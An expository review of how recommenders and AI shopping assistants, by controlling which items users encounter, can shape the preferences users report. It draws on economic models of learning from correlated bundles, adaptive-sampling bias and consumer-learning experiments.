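# Whether AI assistants that control what users encounter change the preferences users report

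## What is a reported preference, and what about it can an assistant change?

A reported preference is what a person says they like or want when asked, whether through a rating, ranking, survey or conversation. Shops, polling firms and economists use these reports as evidence about the person. The evidence is harder to interpret when the system that collects the report also chose what the person encountered beforehand. Two kinds of software now do both. A recommender selects and ranks items for a user, as on the front page of an online shop or music service. A conversational assistant is a chatbot, built on a language model, that asks about needs, presents options and comments on them.

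Suppose a person asks a chatbot for headphones every year. Each time, the chatbot suggests four or five models, nearly all wireless with noise cancelling, and the person buys one. After three years, they say in a survey that noise cancelling matters most to them in headphones. That answer may be accurate, but they may also have given it because they have never worn a pair without noise cancelling, or because the chatbot mentioned the feature in every conversation.

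In ordinary speech, "preference" can mean several things that are distinct in this case. The person's true taste is the value they would actually get from an item, such as how much they would enjoy a light wired pair if they wore one for a month. Their estimated preference is their current belief about that value. The reported preference is what they told the survey, and the choice is the pair they bought. The choice can differ from the other three because people also buy what is in stock or on sale. Whether true taste can change is partly up to the theorist. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) hold it fixed in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, so only the person's estimate changes with experience.

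### Four ways a report can move

The person may learn something about their own taste or draw a wrong conclusion about it. If every comfortable pair of headphones they have owned also had noise cancelling, they may think the noise cancelling made them comfortable. This would change their estimate of their taste without changing the taste itself.

The taste itself may change. Three years of bass-heavy sound might leave someone enjoying a flatter sound less than they would have at the start. This is a preference shift in the strict sense, and the person may not expect it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites work from the 1990s in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes.

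A report can also change while taste and estimate stay the same, because the rating scale or the point of comparison has changed. Someone who has spent an evening reading about expensive headphones may lower their rating of their old pair from eight to six and enjoy it just as much the next morning. A report can also change because different options come to mind. People answering an open question about what matters to them name the features they can think of, so they leave out any they don't know about. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice hiker who does not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which ground is safe to walk on. If asked for requirements, the novice will mention size, price and colour.

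All of these can produce the same answer on a survey, but they need different remedies. A printed list of features would remind users of options that hadn't come to mind, and a fixed comparison pair would keep their rating scale consistent. A month with other headphones might correct a mistaken estimate. If the user's taste has changed, the report has no error to correct, though one may still object to how the change came about.

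### The structure of exposure and its content

Exposure is the set of items, options or viewpoints that a system shows a user. Its structure is how often the items appear, in what order and alongside what, and which ones are left out. Its content is what the items are and what anyone says about them. If an assistant shows the same five pairs of headphones every year but moves one from the bottom of the list to the top, it changes the structure. If it keeps the order but rewrites "heavy" as "solidly built", it changes the content. Similarly, if a reader sees six articles against a tax and then the only one in favour, moving the favourable article to the front would change the structure, while softening it would change the content.

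Experimenters can vary how often options appear while keeping the range of their values the same. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig ran an online game in which 646 people bought imaginary fruits of unknown value. Each fruit in one half had a 25% chance of appearing in each round, and each fruit in the other half had a 50% chance. The values of both groups came from the same range. Players were less likely to have tried the rarer fruits, and so less likely to know what they were worth.

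Outside such games, structure and content are sometimes hard to separate, usually because an option has been left out. Omitting an option changes structure by setting its frequency to zero, and it changes content by altering what the set contains. In the late 1990s Microsoft installed its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and made it the default, which limited users' exposure to competitors such as Netscape Navigator. Della Lena and colleagues treat this as structure because users' experience lacked the variation from which they could have learned about the alternatives. But making a browser the default also suggests that it is the normal one to use, which is content, so the bundling case alone cannot be used to separate the two.

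### Goods that people must try

Control over what people encounter matters partly because they cannot judge everything by inspection. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities buyers can determine before paying, from experience goods, whose qualities buyers can discover only through use. Most products mix the two. A shopper can read the price and weight of headphones on the box but has to wear them to find out whether they pinch after three hours. Later economists added credence qualities, which buyers without expert knowledge cannot easily judge even after use.

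Nelson's distinction concerns what buyers can know about a good. Saracay and colleagues apply it to what people can know about their own wishes. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, or ask for examples or a technical explanation first. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. People also differed in how they categorized the features, and gender was the only one that everyone placed in the same category. However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study shows that examples and explanations help people state a preference, but it did not test whether that preference matched what they would enjoy wearing.

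### Preferences discovered and preferences constructed

There are two classic accounts of where such answers come from. The economist Charles Plott set out one of them, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this account, people have definite tastes but do not know them at first, and come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice" (Plott, quoted in Tufano, *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, 2008). Inconsistent answers are then mistakes that experience should reduce. Braga and Starmer, in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005), consider what follows for the surveys that inform public policy. If Plott is right, the anomalies that experimenters keep finding are errors in what people state and do not refute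 standard theory.

Discovery can stop early, though, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. In each round of the fruit game, players could spend a small budget on bread, worth a known 65 points, or on whichever of ten fruits were available, worth between 50 and 80 points each. They saw only a rough estimate of a fruit's value until they bought a unit, when the software displayed the true value. Of the 299 people who played for 20 rounds, about half had tried everything by the end, and 57.9% had tried every fruit worth more than bread. Three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Their choices looked settled, but for many of them this was partly because they didn't know what the untried fruits were worth.

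The remaining errors were mostly undervaluations, because players bought the fruits they overrated and learned their value, but didn't buy the ones they underrated. By round 20, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average, half the whole range of values. This reduced their earnings only modestly, to 95.4% of the possible maximum in that round. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, reach the same conclusion by argument: choices eventually stabilise, but need not stabilise at true preferences. Learning was easier in the game than in life because players were told a fruit's exact value after a single purchase. The game therefore tested whether people try things, but not whether they can tell how much they value what they tried.

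The rival account, from psychology, is that people often build a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic reached this conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) after reviewing some two decades of experiments. The best-known evidence comes from pairs of gambles that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered to players in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. When the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first.

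Slovic attributes these reversals to the way the form of the answer directs attention. A price is an amount of money, so people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little. When the experimenters replaced some cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts. Reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer. If two fair ways of asking produce opposite rankings, it is hard to say which ranking reports the preference.

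Slovic notes that two teams of economists finally made the reversals disappear in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to the view that preferences are discovered. But the user of a shopping assistant gets repetition at best, and faces no penalty for reporting one preference in a survey and buying something else.

### What each account predicts when a system controls exposure

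Suppose two people with identical tastes use different assistants for three years. If people discover their tastes, the two should disagree mainly about headphones that only one of them has worn. A model that looked unpromising at first, and that the assistant rarely showed, will tend to stay underrated. Using the models they missed for a few weeks should bring their reports together, and the wording of the survey should matter less as they gain experience. If people construct their preferences, the wording should continue to affect their answers, and the same person may rank the wired pair first when choosing and second when naming a price. Trying more headphones need not make the two people agree either, because past exposure has given them different reasons and reference points as well as different evidence.

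Tufano ran a similar experiment with market prices instead of recommendations. After swallowing a 30 ml sample, 200 students named the payment they would require to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. They bid in randomly assigned groups of five or seven over six periods, and the middle bid in each group became that group's price. Tufano found that the group averages drifted apart, whereas they should have stayed about equal if the students were simply discovering how much they disliked the drink. Bids moved towards the prices each group had seen, and group membership accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first period and 57% in the sixth.

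This counts against discovery in its pure form, and Tufano reads it as evidence that markets shape preferences. It is less clear which part of the preference they shape. A student who lowers their bid may now find the drink less nasty, or may only have changed their idea of decent pay for drinking it.

*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 204 participants owned lottery tickets and could sell them in repeated auctions. The going price carried no information about what a ticket was worth to its owner, but valuations still moved towards it. When the auction exposed people to the cost of misjudging their own valuation, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear. Isoni and colleagues nonetheless reject the idea that preferences are completely malleable, and conclude that people have underlying preferences of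 some form, on which irrelevant cues have a lasting effect. This view is a better starting point than either classic account alone because it fits both the remaining influence of the prices and the markets in which reversals died out.

By itself, an unstable report is therefore weak evidence that a preference was constructed. Della Lena and colleagues argue that a consumer with fixed tastes could give shifting and locally inconsistent answers just by learning from goods that keep appearing together. The term "construction" can also mislead. Saracay and colleagues speak of constructing preferences, but each simulated shopper in their model has a fixed target item from the start and only becomes aware of more of that item's features, which is closer to discovery.

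### How recommenders and assistants control exposure

A recommender mostly acts before anyone asks a question. It orders the items on a page, repeats some of them, pairs products or songs, and doesn't show most of the catalogue. The user sees a list and may scroll past it.

Conversational assistants show users far fewer options, and they also talk with them. Shopping assistants such as ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus question the user in a chat, search for products and recommend a few. Saracay and colleagues built a test modelled on these tools. The assistant had a catalogue of 37,570 clothing items, of which it could show ten during the conversation and recommend five at the end. The simulated shoppers began with views on about four of the some 37 features relevant to the item they would have wanted. What else they came to care about depended on which features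 the assistant raised, and on whether it used a question, an example or an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences in advance, but the right item was its final pick only 27.6% of the time when shoppers had to learn their requirements along the way.

The assistant in such a conversation also asks the questions. It decides whether the user rates, ranks or compares products, and which products appear side by side. Doctors faced a version of this problem earlier, when they laid out the options and left the decision to the patient. Slovic recounts the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while the doctor is informing them and framing the alternatives, the doctor helps to make the preference that the consent form will record. MacLean thought doctors should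 do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple guidelines for how.

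## How can the pattern of exposure mislead people about their own tastes?

People can misjudge their own tastes even if nobody tells them anything false. Della Lena and colleagues built a formal model of how this happens when goods keep appearing together. In the model, a provider such as a shop or platform chooses what a consumer with fixed tastes tries, and the consumer estimates from experience how much they value each good.

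### How the consumer learns

Each experience in the model is a bundle, which consists of the goods a person tries at one time and the amount of each. The goods can be separate products or features of a single product. The person's enjoyment of a bundle, u, is

u = α + x′β + ε

x lists the amounts in the bundle, β lists what one unit of each good is truly worth to the person, and x′β is the total value of the goods they got. The person knows the baseline α, which is how much they would enjoy the experience without any of the goods (for example, wearing a plain pair of headphones). The last term, ε, is the effect of luck on their enjoyment, such as from a good mood or a noisy train, and it has mean zero and variance σ².

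The person looks back over everything they have tried and uses least squares to pick the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual enjoyment. It would take experiments to find out whether real people learn like this, but the assumption credits the consumer with good reasoning. If luck follows a normal distribution, least squares gives the same answers as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs rationally, would give someone who started with no firm opinion, so the mistakes in the model don't come from careless thinking.

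What the person can learn depends on the matrix Z = X′X, where X has one row for each bundle they have tried. If every good is either present or absent, the diagonal of Z counts how often each good has appeared, and the other entries count how often each pair has appeared together. The inverse of Z, which Della Lena and colleagues call W, measures the remaining uncertainty. Multiplying a diagonal entry of W by σ² gives the variance of the estimate for that good. The other entries show how the errors in two estimates are related. If the entry for two goods is negative, someone who has overrated one of them has probably underrated the other. This is typical of goods that have appeared in the same bundle, because the person can estimate their combined value more precisely than their separate values.

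After each new bundle, the person revises their estimates, β̂, by the rule

β̂(t) = β̂(t−1) + ωΔu, with ω = Wx / (1 + x′Wx)

The term Δu is the consumption surprise, the gap between the enjoyment the person expected and the enjoyment they had. The vector ω divides the surprise among the goods, using W as it was before the new experience. A good that wasn't in the bundle can still receive a share if a chain of past pairings connects it to one that was.

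Della Lena and colleagues illustrate this with four goods in a line. The person has tried each good once by itself and has also tried each neighboring pair together. They now try the first good alone again and enjoy it by one unit more than they expected. Under the update rule, their estimate for the first good rises by 0.38. Their estimate for the second falls by 0.15, because they now attribute more of their enjoyment of the first two together to the first. With a lower estimate for the second, they attribute more of their enjoyment of the second and third together to the third, so its estimate rises by 0.06. The estimate for the fourth falls by 0.03.

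### Two features, together and apart

As a smaller example, suppose someone has worn three pairs of headphones: one with noise cancelling, one with soft pads, and one with both. Each feature has appeared twice and the two have appeared together once, so Z has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Noise cancelling is truly worth 1.00 to them and the pads are worth 1.25. They happened to try the noise-cancelling pair on a good day, which added 0.2 to their enjoyment, and the other two on bad days, which took 0.2 off the soft pair and 0.3 off the pair with both. Least squares then gives them estimates of 1.10 for noise cancelling and 0.95 for the pads. They overrate noise cancelling by 0.10, underrate the pads by 0.30, and would say in a survey that noise cancelling matters more to them.

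Suppose the next pair an assistant recommends has both features. The person expects to enjoy it 2.05 more than a plain pair, but on average they will enjoy it 2.25 more, which is 0.20 better than expected. Their history gives them no reason to credit one feature more than the other, so both estimates rise by 0.04. The estimate for the pads gets closer to the truth, but the estimate for noise cancelling, which was already too high, rises to 1.14.

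If the next pair has only noise cancelling, it disappoints them by 0.10 on average, and their estimate for that feature falls to 1.06. Their estimate for the pads rises to 0.97, even though this pair doesn't have them, because they now credit the pads with more of their enjoyment of the earlier pair that had both. The errors in the two estimates shrink to 0.06 and −0.28. Only the pairing of the features differs from before, while the features themselves and the person's tastes are the same.

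Wearing more headphones with both features would not correct the person's errors. Their estimates would approach, on average, 1.20 for noise cancelling and 1.05 for soft pads. They could then predict exactly how much they would enjoy such headphones, but they would be wrong by 0.20 about each feature, which is double their original error about noise cancelling. They would also still rank the two features in the wrong order. If a person with the same tastes and history next wore one pair with only noise cancelling and one with only soft pads, their estimates would reach 1.025 and 1.075 on average, which is the right order. After two more pairs each, these two people would give opposite answers in a survey.

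### Bundles that hold no surprise

In this example, the overestimate and the underestimate eventually cancel, so the bundle turns out as the person expected. Proposition 3 in the paper concerns such bundles. A provider that knows someone's errors can offer one straight away by mixing the goods in the right proportions. At the start of the example, this would be a pair with three parts noise cancelling to one part padding, because three errors of 0.10 offset one of 0.30. On average, the person would get what they expected and have no reason to revise either estimate, so the provider could keep selling to them based on those estimates.

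Other mixtures move the estimates in different directions. For the person in the example, the result depends on how much padding comes with each unit of noise cancelling:

| Padding per unit of noise cancelling | Average surprise | Estimate for noise cancelling (overrated) | Estimate for padding (underrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Unpleasant | Falls | Rises |
| Exactly 1/3 | None | Stays the same | Stays the same |
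| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Pleasant | Rises | Falls |
| Between 1/2 and 2 | Pleasant | Rises | Rises |
| More than 2 | Pleasant | Falls | Rises |

When one feature dominates, the person can tell where the surprise came from, and both errors shrink. Between 1/3 and 1/2 units of padding, both errors grow. Della Lena and colleagues stress that a provider could use this effect to make overrated goods more overrated and underrated goods more underrated. In this example the effect is tiny. With 0.4 units of padding, the estimate for noise cancelling rises by about 0.007 and the estimate for padding falls by about 0.001. The range is also narrow and moves after every experience because the errors change, so a provider would need to know a great deal about someone to stay within it.

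### When people eventually learn the truth

Proposition 4 gives the condition under which the person eventually learns their true tastes. It uses the eigenvectors of Z, which are combinations of the goods, and their eigenvalues, which measure how much the person has learned about each combination from their history. In the headphones example, the sum of the two features has an eigenvalue of 3 and the difference between them has an eigenvalue of 1, so the person knows more about what the features are worth together than about which is worth more.

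Estimates converge on true tastes if and only if the smallest eigenvalue grows without limit. Each pair of headphones with both features adds 2 to the eigenvalue for the sum and nothing to the eigenvalue for the difference, so if every pair has both, the person never finds out which feature they prefer. The condition also fails if the provider stops offering a good or always combines two goods in the same proportions. If the person has never had those two goods in any other proportions, they can only treat them as a single good.

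### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

Providers rarely know how far off someone's estimates of their own tastes are, but they often know what the person has tried. Proposition 5 shows that this is enough for them to speed up or slow down learning. Popularity-biased exposure repeats the combination most common in the person's history, which has the largest eigenvalue. Correlation-breaking exposure uses the combination the person knows least about, which has the smallest eigenvalue. Della Lena and colleagues compare bundles of equal size, meaning that the squared amounts in each bundle add up to one.

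In the line of four goods, the popular combination contains some of every good but gives more weight to the middle two. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest starts at 4.41, and a high ratio means the person knows much more about some combinations than others. One popularity-biased bundle raises the ratio to 5.41, while one correlation-breaking bundle lowers it to 2.78. The total variance of the four estimates starts at 2.19σ². The popularity-biased bundle reduces it by about 0.04σ², and the correlation-breaking bundle reduces it by 0.50σ², about twelve times as much.

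Popularity-biased exposure slows a person's learning about their own tastes but doesn't reverse it. However, the person soon has little left to learn from it. Even if the provider repeated the popular combination forever, the total variance would only fall to 1.96σ², about a tenth below its starting value.

The correlation-breaking bundle is harder to put into practice because half of its amounts are negative. In the line, it consists of the second and fourth goods minus the first and third. Negative amounts make sense for features that a designer can turn up or down from a standard setting, such as the warmth of a pullover, but a music service can't play a negative number of songs. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that the service could approximate the bundle by giving more weight to goods with weak links to the rest of the person's history.

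The quality of the approximation depends on which goods the provider picks. In the line, the two end goods have the weakest links. An equal mixture of them would reduce the total variance by 0.22σ², less than the 0.28σ² from offering one end good alone. An equal mixture of the first and third goods, which the person has never had together, would reduce the variance by 0.34σ². So unfamiliar items help most when the provider combines them in a way that separates the goods the person has confused.

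Della Lena and colleagues compare popularity-biased exposure with Netflix's "Top 10" lists and Amazon's "Best Sellers" rankings, and correlation-breaking exposure with Spotify's "Discover Weekly" playlist. The comparison with bestseller lists is loose, because those lists show what other people bought. In the model, popularity means what is common in one person's history, or in the history of a group who have all tried the same things. For a listener who has only heard jazz, a chart of the week's top pop songs could break more correlations than another playlist built around their habits.

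### What a seller gains

Whether a provider would want people to learn their own tastes depends on where its profit comes from. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist selling to one consumer over two periods. The monopolist charges whatever the consumer estimates a bundle is worth. It knows both these estimates and the consumer's true tastes, cares mainly about the second period, and can rely on experience to change the estimates.

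Suppose a monopolist sells two pairs of headphones, A and B, which each cost 40 to make. A is truly worth 100 to the consumer and B is worth 120, but the consumer believes that A is worth 130 and B is worth 110. The monopolist can make 90 on A while the consumer stays wrong, but only 80 on B if they learn the truth, so by Proposition 6 it will try to protect the mistaken belief. Selling A alone in the first period would disappoint the consumer and lower the price the monopolist could charge later, so it starts with a bundle that keeps their opinion of A high. If B were truly worth 140, the monopolist could make 100 on it, and would choose a first bundle that taught the consumer how good B is. If the consumer's favourite already has the highest true margin, the monopolist has no reason to steer them to the other product, but it will still avoid letting them find out if they overrate their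 favourite.

Profit can therefore favour either learning or ignorance. Della Lena and colleagues use Microsoft Office as an example of learning. Many early buyers wanted Word and thought little of Excel until the bundle led them to use it. The example fits the theory, but the researchers didn't measure what those buyers believed before or after.

Proposition 7 covers a monopolist that knows neither the consumer's tastes nor their errors and must offer the same bundle in both periods. If it expects the consumer to be disappointed, it should choose popularity-biased exposure, because a bad surprise lowers their estimates least where they are most certain. If it expects them to be pleased, it should choose correlation-breaking exposure, because a good surprise raises their estimates most where they are least certain. This result depends on the awkward assumption that the monopolist expects the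 same surprise from every bundle. Elsewhere in the model, the expected surprise depends on the consumer's errors about the goods in the bundle. If those errors average zero, an uninformed monopolist has no reason to expect a surprise in either direction.

Della Lena and colleagues also work out who loses from mistaken estimates. With A priced at 130, the consumer pays 30 more than the headphones are worth to them. The monopolist makes 90, compared with the 80 it would have made by selling B to someone who knew their own tastes. The consumer loses 30 and the monopolist gains 10, so together they are worse off by 20, because the consumer bought the less valuable headphones. If the consumer had valued A correctly at 100 and still underrated B at 110, the monopolist would have sold them B for 110. The consumer would have gained 10 at the monopolist's expense, leaving the total unchanged. Misjudging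 one's own tastes can therefore benefit the buyer when it only lowers the price. In the model, it never increases the total benefit to buyer and seller, and it reduces that total when it leads to the sale of a less valuable product.

### Do the errors point in any particular direction?

Correlated exposure by itself doesn't favour any particular good. The person in the headphones example overrated noise cancelling because they happened to try it on a good day. Someone with the opposite luck would overrate the pads, and using both features together would preserve that error too. As long as the provider sets the sequence of bundles in advance, the estimates are right on average across many people with the same history. A survey of thousands of them could measure their average taste accurately, even if many individual answers were wrong.

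So a provider can push people's errors in a chosen direction only if it knows what the errors are. Della Lena and colleagues argue that such knowledge is plausible if the consumer in the model stands for a whole population, because a platform can run surveys and market experiments that no individual could. But averaging over a population also removes most of the errors. If 10,000 people have the same history and independent luck, the typical error in their average estimate is a hundredth of the typical error for one person. Unless something such as an advertising campaign had misled everyone in the same way, the platform would have little left to exploit in the average and would need to know the errors of individuals.

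However, the estimates are unbiased only if the sequence of bundles doesn't depend on how much the person enjoyed the earlier ones, and most recommenders show people more of what they seemed to like. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this tends to make people underrate everything. Their theorem applies to anyone who averages the results from several options while a procedure decides which option to try next. It assumes that better past results from an option never make the procedure less likely to choose it, and that the results of an option the procedure passes over don't affect its choice among the others. The average result for each option is then too low in expectation, unless the number of times the procedure tries that option doesn't depend on the option's results.

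Suppose someone tries two songs, each of which they have a 50% chance of enjoying on any given day. The recommender then replays the one they enjoyed more, or the first if there is a tie. By the formula in Nie and colleagues, the person will on average conclude that they enjoy each song 43.75% of the time. The estimate is too low because a song they dislike isn't replayed if they enjoyed the other one, so their bad first impression isn't corrected.

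The same thing happens if the system shows disappointing items less often instead of dropping them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an item's true value is zero and each experience of it varies around that value with a standard deviation of one. A person tries the item twice, then ten more times if the average is positive or once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of people end up with a negative one. An initial average of +1 is expected to shrink to about 0.17 after ten more tries, but an initial average of −1 is expected to shrink only to −0.67 after one more.

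Denrell also proves the reverse, that showing people more of what disappointed them makes them overrate it on average. A provider could therefore push estimates up or down by reacting to ratings, without knowing anyone's true taste, because each rating gives it a hint about the person's luck. Careful thinking only partly protects people. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners have no bias when averaged across everyone, but in the standard case of normal distributions, most of them still end up with estimates below the average true value if good early experiences lead to more exposure.

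Exposure that responds to past enjoyment also complicates the condition for eventual learning. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem by Lai and Wei that guarantees convergence in this situation. Like Della Lena and colleagues, Lai and Wei require the smallest eigenvalue to grow without limit, but they also require it to grow faster than the logarithm of the largest. This extra requirement is mild because logarithms grow slowly. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a system could show someone their favourites far more often than anything else, as long as it kept returning to the alternatives.

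Knowing how certain to be about an estimate is harder than converging on the right one. Khamaru and colleagues simulated a learner with two equally good options and a rule that mostly picked whichever had done better so far. After 1,000 choices, the errors in the learner's estimates didn't follow the usual bell curve, so standard confidence intervals were wrong. A person who learns their tastes from a feed that works this way could misjudge both those tastes and how sure to be about them.

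### Are single goods the best teachers?

Della Lena and colleagues conclude that people learn fastest when they try one good at a time and each good comes up equally often. With n goods and t experiences, the total variance is then σ²n²/t, and no other sequence of bundles gives a lower one. This result depends on the rule that all bundles have the same size, which means an equal mixture of two goods contains only about 0.71 units of each and gives the person a weaker taste of both.

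Many bundles don't follow the equal-size rule. Headphones with soft pads and noise cancelling have the full amount of each. With three goods and three experiences, the total variance is 3σ² if the person tries each good once by itself, and 2.25σ² if they try the three possible pairs with a full unit of each good. Pairing makes the goods harder to tell apart, but the person tries each one twice, which more than makes up for this. Under the equal-size rule, the same three pairs would give 4.5σ².

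Statisticians have studied this as a problem about weighing objects. *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* (2018) reports that weighing every possible group of three gives the lowest total variance for six objects on a spring balance. This is slightly less than half the total variance from weighing the objects one by one, for the same number of weighings. The advantage is larger with a two-pan balance. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes eight weighings of eight objects, with every object on one pan or the other each time. The variance for each object is σ²/8, compared with σ² if each object is weighed once by itself. Putting an object on the second pan corresponds to using a negative amount in correlation-breaking exposure.

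According to the same work, the advantage would be smaller if a heavier load made the balance less accurate. People may well have a similar problem, since someone who tries five new features at once might pay little attention to any of them. In that case, people could learn more about their tastes by trying goods one at a time. The best size of bundle depends on how much noise each extra item adds, and Della Lena and colleagues assume that it adds none.

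People also can't learn from single goods alone whether two features are worth more to them together than separately. They have to try the features together. Della Lena and colleagues extend the model to cover this case, in which a person needs to try both single goods and pairs.

People can also misjudge features because they misremember the baseline. Suppose someone remembers plain headphones as 0.3 worse than they are. When they try a pair with one extra feature, they credit the feature with that 0.3. If they only ever try features one at a time, they will overrate each by 0.3 on average, and more experience of the same kind won't correct this. With the history in the headphones example, which included one pair with both features, they would overrate each by only 0.2. Everyone who misremembers the baseline in the same way would make the same mistake, so a seller could charge more for every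 feature without designing bundles to deceive them. People can avoid the mistake by treating the baseline as unknown and estimating it along with the value of each feature, for instance by wearing the plain pair again.

### An illustration from the film industry

Della Lena and colleagues apply the model to films, treating each film as a bundle and its actors as the goods. They use 680 films released between 1964 and 2020, with 121 actors who each appear in at least six films with box office data. They treat the world's audience as the consumer and use inflation-adjusted box office earnings as a proxy for enjoyment. They then use a least squares regression to estimate how much each actor adds to a film's earnings.

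The results show the effects of correlated exposure in real data. William Shatner and Leonard Nimoy almost always appeared together, in the *Star Trek* films. They have by far the largest weights, with opposite signs, in the combination with the smallest eigenvalue, so the data contain the least information about the difference between them. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films in the sample, so the regression can't separate their contributions at all. When *Thor: Ragnarok* came out in 2017, the estimate for Cate Blanchett, who was in it, jumped. The estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and the one for Samuel L. Jackson rose, although the data don't list any of them in the film.

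Della Lena and colleagues say the exercise is an illustration, not support for the model or evidence of cause and effect. These changes follow from the arithmetic of least squares and would appear in any data where actors share films. Testing the theory would require asking filmgoers whether *Thor: Ragnarok* had changed their opinion of Leonardo DiCaprio.

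## Do people learn their tastes in the way the theory assumes?

Della Lena and colleagues assume that people learn from surprises, divide the credit among goods that have appeared together, and make no allowance for goods they were never shown. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied all three habits, but usually by asking questions that have a right answer, such as whether a raft is well made, and seldom by asking what people like.

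### How people share out the credit

In *Consumer Learning and Brand Equity* (van Osselaer and Alba, 2000), forty students read descriptions of whitewater rafts and tried to learn what made a good one. In one version, every good raft had the brand name Hypalon and a tubular floor, and every poor one had the name Riken and an I-beam floor. A control group read descriptions of 12 such rafts. Another group first read four extra descriptions, which gave the brand and quality but not the floor.

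The students then judged whether eight new rafts were good or poor. The floor's weight was the share of tubular-floored rafts they judged good minus the share of I-beam-floored rafts they judged good. In the control group, the floor's weight was 0.73 and the brand's was 0.28. In the group that had first seen the brand by itself, the floor's weight was only 0.19 and the brand's was 0.69. Results were similar when a physical part, such as the frame, replaced the brand. Across both versions, seeing four early rafts cut the floor's weight from 0.60 to 0.21. Psychologists call this blocking, in which people learn little about a new cue once an earlier one already predicts the outcome.

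Least squares gives the same result if the students assumed that the four early rafts had neither kind of floor. The brand alone would then account for the quality. But rafts have floors even when a description doesn't mention them, so a careful reasoner would have concluded that either the brand or the floor could be responsible.

The control group also had no way to separate the effects of the two features. A least-squares learner with no prior opinion would have to treat them as one feature, yet the students gave the floor more than twice the weight of the brand. Van Osselaer and Alba attribute this to people seeing a physical attribute as a more likely cause of quality than a name. So two people with different ideas about causes could draw different conclusions from the same correlated exposure, which the model doesn't allow for.

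The order of experiences matters too. Van Osselaer and Janiszewski (2001), in *Two Ways of Learning Brand Associations*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people tasted eight samples of baked goods. The four that tasted best were labeled "Treats with Nu-Oil", "Goodies", "Treats" and "Goodies with Oilean", in that order. Each ingredient appeared once, in a product that also tasted good without it. Least squares ignores order and would give neither ingredient any credit on these four samples. But the tasters associated Nu-Oil with good taste more strongly than they did Oilean.

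A simpler rule, which psychologists call the delta rule, reproduces this. It gives every item in the bundle the same fraction of the surprise and leaves absent items alone. Suppose good taste counts as 1, all estimates start at 0 and the fraction is 0.4:

| Sample | Expected | Surprise | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats with Nu-Oil | 0 | 1 | Treats 0.40, Nu-Oil 0.40 |
| Goodies | 0 | 1 | Goodies 0.40 |
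| Treats | 0.40 | 0.60 | Treats 0.64 |
| Goodies with Oilean | 0.40 | 0.60 | Goodies 0.64, Oilean 0.24 |

Nu-Oil ends up at 0.40 and Oilean at 0.24. A least-squares learner would have lowered Nu-Oil's value after the third sample, because Treats had tasted good without it. In the notation of Della Lena and colleagues, the delta rule replaces ω with a constant times x, so it doesn't use W.

If people learn by the delta rule, part of the theory fails, because a film could not change anyone's opinion of an actor who wasn't in it. The central problem would remain, though. In the headphones example, someone who only wears pairs with both features would still rank the two features in the wrong order. Correlation-breaking exposure would still help them, but more slowly, because wearing a pair with only noise cancelling would correct their estimate for that feature but not their estimate for the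 pads.

Van Osselaer and Janiszewski also found that features don't always compete for credit. They argue from four studies that people learn in two ways. When people are trying to predict a benefit that matters to them, they divide the credit among the features. Otherwise, each feature's link to the benefit grows stronger every time the two appear together, whatever else is present. In the first study, people learned in both ways at once. Features competed to predict the benefit people were focusing on, but not a second benefit that came with it.

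Someone who compares headphones carefully may learn roughly as the theory says, but someone who lets a playlist run in the background may just come to associate the most frequent songs with a pleasant afternoon. That listener's tastes depend a good deal on how often a song plays and hardly at all on which other songs are on the playlist.

In the fourth study, the researchers were able to get people to rely on the stored pairings instead of what they had learned by predicting, by asking them to look back over their experiences with the products. A survey that asks people which features they have enjoyed could therefore get different answers from the ones they would act on in a shop.

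People can also reassign credit after they have first given it. In *Locus of Equity and Brand Extension*, van Osselaer and Alba report that promoting a product by its attributes can shift credit from the brand to the attribute, which makes the brand's other products less attractive. The shift happened when the learning environment left little ambiguity, but not when it left a lot. This fits the theory, in which people can reassign credit only if their experiences let them tell the features apart.

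### First impressions that nobody corrects

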